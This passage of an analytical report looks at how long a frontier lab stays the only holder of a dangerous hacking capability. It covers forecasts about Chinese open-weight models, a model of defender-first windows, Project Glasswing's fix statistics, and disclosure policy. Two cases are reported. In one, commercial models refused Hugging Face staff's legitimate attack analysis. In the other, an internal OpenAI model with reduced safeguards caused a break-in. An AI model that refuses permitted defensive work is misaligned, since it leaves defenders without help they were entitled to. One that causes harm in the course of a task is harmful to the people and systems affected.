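The wording about China is ambiguous. A year to a year and a half from the speech would be April to October 2027, but "later" more naturally means after other companies' systems arrive, which would put the end of the range some months after October. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) instead reports the forecast as "within a year and a half", which would allow any date up to October 2027.

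When Clark's forecast came true depends on what counts as "these capabilities". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported in June that security researchers considered GLM-5.2, from China's Zhipu AI, equal to Mythos in some bug-finding tasks. That would have fulfilled the forecast in 11 weeks, but it covered only part of what Clark was describing. CAISI, the American government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

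Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much better match. It performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, although neither model completed AISI's hardest simulated network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights less than seven months after the speech, so Clark's forecast was at least five months too long by either reading of his words, though the version Semafor reported was correct. If Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 counts, as Anthropic's researchers concluded, the forecast was about seven months too long.

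Not everyone can run every downloadable model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives that model's size as three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, those would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A criminal group could rent suitable machines, but a lone hobbyist would need a smaller model. Clark forecast only that such downloadable models would exist, so the hardware requirement doesn't change the score.

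By October, Clark was giving a shorter estimate, that Chinese models were about six months to a year behind, according to 快科技's *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026). The low end agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for hacking that month, but Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 after less than five months.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham, April 2026 | Other companies release similar models | October 2026 to October 2027 | April 2026 for the early version, perhaps August for the stronger one |
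| Jack Clark, April 2026 | Other companies have similar systems | In a few months | The same |
| Jack Clark, April 2026 | Chinese open-weight models have the capabilities | April to October 2027, or later | September to November 2026 |
| Jie Tang, June 2026 | China has a model equal to Mythos | By the end of 2026 | September to November 2026 |

The forecast by Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, appears in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tang had a commercial reason to sound confident, but the forecast turned out to be right.

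Graham's forecast changed as other people repeated it. He had predicted that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, and they did so in less than six. But Emanuel Salmona, who runs Nagomi Security, told Nolan that Anthropic's people expected such a capability to be "broadly available" in six to 18 months. If that means weights that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro fit the forecast, arriving after almost seven months.

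The two forecasts that clearly missed were both too long. That is weak evidence of a general bias, because all four forecasts concern the same model and the same few months, so unexpectedly fast progress that spring could have made several of them wrong. Dborin's prediction that an open model would draw level on 3 December was too early. A forecaster might reasonably shorten an estimate like Clark's a little, but four related cases can't show by how much.

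### Whether history applies to AI at all

Most of the historical record seems irrelevant to AI, which differs from crystals, forceps and patents. Software needs no new factory, developers use existing models to build better ones, and the technology is improving unusually fast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A hazard rate estimated from twentieth-century chemical firms, or even from software flaws before 2017, could be many times too low.

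The obvious response is to give most weight to recent AI cases. The six finished AI cases alone give a median of three months. Suppose each historical case adds to the data one ending and 3.4 years of exclusivity, the average time before competitors entered the market with major products between 1967 and 1986. Adding one such case raises the median to six and a half months, adding three raises it to 11 months, and reaching two years takes about 30. Giving history a modest weight therefore still implies an exclusive period of months for a capability like those six.

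The reply works less well for capabilities unlike those six, all of which several groups wanted and knew how to pursue. No recent AI case closely matches a laboratory finding something nobody else is looking for. The only real evidence about such finds comes from scientific papers, protein structures and classified discoveries, and it suggests that they could stay unreleased for years or decades.

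Even the recent AI data may soon be out of date. They come from a time when leading developers sold most of their best models, and the lags could grow rather than shrink if developers began to keep those models private.

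## What the estimate implies for withholding dangerous AI capabilities

When several laboratories are close to the same AI capability, the first to reach it can expect to be the only one with it for roughly one to seven months. Whether that laboratory should withhold it depends on what defenders can do in that time, and on whether withholding delays attackers or mostly delays other defenders.

Commey's July 2026 mathematical model of this choice has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get a substitute while the original is restricted. They may steal the model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or download a rival's version. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who look after software. Those the developer has not chosen for early access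 also need a substitute, but they have less money and cannot steal one.

### Who has to wait

In the model, members of each group find a substitute at a constant hazard λ, so after t years of restriction, a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the group has one. If the developer had released the original at the start, everyone would have it, so release would have added access for the remaining share, e^(−λt).

In Commey's example, sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. After a year of restriction, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. Release would have helped the remaining 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders.

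Commey calls this access inversion. If later years count for less, at a discount rate of ρ, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect the equivalent of λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)] years with the capability under restriction. This rises with λ, so restriction favours adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.1 years with the capability and defenders get 1.9.

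Access inversion alone does not justify release. Opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release gives nearly all of them a capability they would otherwise lack. The inversion also disappears if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If defenders took eight months on average and adversaries took five years, release would help 82 per cent of the adversaries and only 22 per cent of the defenders.

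Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31 per cent, permanent restriction in 18 per cent and open weights with few restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities. Permanent restriction came out best in 32 per cent of combinations when Commey widened the range of assumptions, and in 8 per cent when Commey narrowed it.

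### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a capability before the public does. It gives them a head start only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance of this is

P = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the hazard rate at which a defender finishes a repair, which takes 1/μ years on average. Adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, which takes 1/λ years on average, and the window lasts τ years. The first factor is the chance that the defender finishes before the adversary if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

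For a six-month window and repairs that take three months on average, τ is 0.5 years and μ is 4 per year. If adversaries take six months on average, λ is 2 per year and defenders finish first about 63 per cent of the time. If adversaries take one month on average, λ is 12 per year and the chance falls to 25 per cent.

| Average repair time | Window | Adversaries average six months | Adversaries average one month |
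|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Six months | 63% | 25% |
| Three months | 12 months | 67% | 25% |
| Six weeks | Six months | 79% | 40% |
| One year | Six months | 26% | 8% |

Doubling the window barely helps here, because one side has usually finished within six months. Halving the repair time helps much more.

The formula assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced date, that adversaries and defenders progress independently at constant rates, and that a substitute either works or does not. It also treats all defenders as a single defender and ignores faulty repairs and leaks from the chosen recipients. Assuming a constant rate makes short windows look more useful than they are, because it gives defenders some chance of finishing on the first day, before they could have tested anything.

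Commey chose the example rates to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. The example adversary takes just over a year on average, which is slow given that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months. With those rates, the best window lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading the figure as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

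### What Project Glasswing repaired

Project Glasswing is the largest defender-first window so far. About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new groups included power, healthcare and communications organisations.

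By 22 May, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot see most of what partners repair in their own software. They can measure only Anthropic's separate search of open-source programs, which Anthropic (2026) tracks on a public dashboard.

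| Open-source findings by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of what Anthropic reported to them and less than 2 per cent of what its models had found.

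*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the broader count at 421 in September. Maintainers therefore kept releasing fixes, but only about 200 in two months.

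In May Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. By then they had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. The average leaves out the other 455, so it has the same bias as any survival estimate that drops unfinished cases.

Dividing the total time reports have been open by the number of fixes avoids this bias. Assuming the 5,087 reports had been open for two months on average, repairs would take an average of about 16 months. That may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some will be false alarms. If all 629 fixes came from the 1,862 checked reports, the average would be about six months. With average repair times of six to 16 months, a six-month window against adversaries who take six months on average would succeed between 20 and 44 per cent of the time, compared with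 the 63 per cent calculated earlier.

People are more of a bottleneck than models. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones.

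Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600, although some of these may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

Attackers have so far used very few of the flaws. By November VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, or 1.3 per cent. Garrity concluded that, so far, advanced AI models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

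The low rate is weak evidence that early access helped, because attackers exploited flaws found without AI at about the same rate. Attacks also take time to appear. In the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and first known attack was 80 days for flaws that attackers used. The count also leaves out most of the 37,966, because it covers only flaws with a public record.

### Is withholding worth it?

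The main argument for withholding a capability is that it gives developers time to fix flaws in their software. Anthropic made this argument in May, when it wrote that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Firefox is the best example in favour of withholding, since Mozilla had staff ready to fix the flaws the model found. Fixes to widely used programs also protect people who never had access to the model.

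But some of the fastest repairs did not need a withheld model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic attributes the speed to firms repairing their own software without going through volunteers. The time gained by withholding a model is therefore most useful to organisations with engineers to spare, and much less useful to a volunteer with a queue of reports.

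Critics also object that withholding shuts out small defenders. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points to schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford strong defences, and to European governments that had little access. According to *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, 50 companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. The model is probably weakest on unusual software, such as that in medical devices, where a specialist's knowledge would help most. An attacker with that knowledge could use the model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss.

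A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shows how restrictions can hamper defenders. When its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran on the company's own computers. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause of the break-in. Withholding a model from the public does not protect outsiders from accidents during its developer's own tests. However, Commey cautions that the case does not show that releasing the model would have prevented the attack.

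The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns more broadly that restrictions let a few companies and government agencies decide who may use the best AI, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but does not accept it as a lasting policy. Expanding access from 50 organisations to 200 partly addresses the complaint about small defenders, but the complaint about power remains because Anthropic still chooses the organisations.

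Some critics suspect that withholding is mainly marketing. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which itself sells data about software flaws, wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign", given how little evidence came with it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

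Withholding can give defenders useful time even when the company also benefits from the publicity, but the company's motive affects when withholding ends. Commey notes that restricted access protects a developer's revenue and its hold over customers even if it gives defenders no head start, so a developer may restrict access for too long. A company can also release too early to win users, while other people are harmed by misuse. Published repair times would help outsiders judge both risks.

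### Withholding together

A single developer cannot withhold a capability for long if its rivals release it. Just Security argues that safeguards work only if every developer of equally dangerous models adopts them, including Chinese developers of open-weight models, and that this will take regulation and negotiation.

The forecast for close rivals shows how much longer an agreement could keep a capability restricted. With three rivals who would each take 12 months on average to release it, and a leak taking five years on average, the median time until the restriction ended was 2.6 months. If two of the rivals also agree to withhold the capability, only the third rival's release or a leak can end the restriction, and the median rises to 6.9 months. If all three agree, only a leak can end it, and the median is about three and a half years.

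These medians are based on the assumption that only the first holder can leak. If all four laboratories already had the capability and were equally likely to leak it, the last figure would fall to ten months. Agreements therefore work much better when the members also have good security.

Leading American developers have already withheld similar capabilities at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they were restricting access to their cryptographic findings. But Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier, so an agreement between American companies would not have kept comparable hacking ability from the public.

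Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to go much further and build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, though they acknowledge that this would be difficult. A halt would apply to development itself, whereas an agreement to withhold leaves each laboratory free to build the capability and use it internally.

### Announcing or staying silent

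Announcing a withheld capability lets defenders prepare but also encourages rivals to develop it. The announcement is more useful if defenders can act on it without details that would also help attackers.

Publishing a specific flaw gives attackers the most help. Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*, reports that attacks on a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, began within nine hours of its disclosure. But keeping a flaw secret does not remove it, and Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, stress that someone else can still find it. Security researchers therefore usually agree on an embargo.

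Defenders could act even though Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms in December, because the advice to adopt the newer standards is the same whichever older algorithm is weak. But the lack of detail caused confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two American government notices from the same day. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency alone warned of "a significant threat" to sensitive information. Owners of bitcoin could not tell whether the weaknesses affected it.

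By contrast, Anthropic had published the details of its July attacks on HAWK and a weakened form of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication gave attackers nothing to exploit.

A developer can also commit to a finding without revealing it. For each flaw, Anthropic's ledger lists a hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work back from the code to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. Laboratories could use hashes to record which capabilities they had and when, which would give researchers the dates they now lack. The hash proves only that the details have not changed since it was published. Anthropic's commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the hashes.

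### Capabilities with a fix and without one

Giving defenders access first works best for software flaws, because the model that finds a flaw can help defenders fix it. Replacing encryption takes longer, but a replacement already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to it by several years, and their critical systems are due to finish first. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already changing its encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026).

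Suppose an organisation takes two years on average to switch. If adversaries need five years on average to find the same weakness, the organisation has a 71 per cent chance of finishing first, provided the developer never publishes. If adversaries average one year, the chance is 33 per cent.

Some capabilities have no comparable fix. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to use than to defend against, and Just Security doubts that the Glasswing approach would suit other kinds of risk. If protection took ten years on average and adversaries needed six months, withholding the capability for six months would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

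Withholding a dangerous capability is useful even when no fix exists, because fewer people can cause the harm during the delay. But without a fix there is no natural date for release, so a developer would need to withhold the capability for years or remove it from the model before release. The time rivals have taken to match leading AI models suggests that one developer could not keep a general ability to itself for that long. The case for agreements and security is therefore strongest where no fix exists.

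### What a short window asks of policy

If the window will last only months, the capacity to repair flaws has to exist before it opens. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and made $100 million in usage credits available. But credits mostly help people find flaws, and maintainers also need paid time to fix them. Cornelißen's small scanning service checks every finding before reporting it and, by its own account, developers have fixed the flaws in 80 per cent of its 120 reports. The service is promoting itself and has far fewer reports to handle, but its results suggest that careful checking can save maintainers' time.

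Governments can pay for repairs that no company has a reason to fund. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. The announcement gave no repair times. The Stimson Center notes that the same administration had proposed cutting the 2027 budget of the country's cybersecurity agency by $700 million.

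Developers could also start the window earlier. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced partner access. If rivals are only months behind, six weeks is a large part of the time available. Agreements between developers would help keep a rival's launch from cutting the window short, but they need to be in place before anyone has a finished product and a launch date. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic proposed the narrower step of having developers tell one another about serious risks and ways to reduce them.

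Governments need to be told before the public if they have to protect their own systems or coordinate a replacement, as with encryption. An executive order of 2 June provides for federal screening of some leading models for up to 30 days before release. Telling governments early is also risky, because intelligence agencies collect software flaws to use against other countries. A developer that wants a flaw fixed should therefore tell the agency responsible for defence and agree on a date for telling the software's maker.

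Theft can end the withholding period before any rival catches up, and wider access makes theft harder to prevent. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. If each partner had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker in, the median time to the first breach would be about 17 months with 50 partners and about four months with 200. Such a breach may let an attacker use the model only until the developer notices and cuts off access. Theft of the model's weights would be far worse, because the developer could not take them back.

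Commey suggests basing the length of a restriction on what defenders have finished, such as tested fixes and protected systems, rather than on a fixed number of months. The developer would review the restriction whenever a comparable foreign model appeared, the cost of running one fell sharply, or promised fixes were not delivered. If adversaries already have a substitute, continued restriction may hold back only opportunistic attackers and the defenders still waiting for access.
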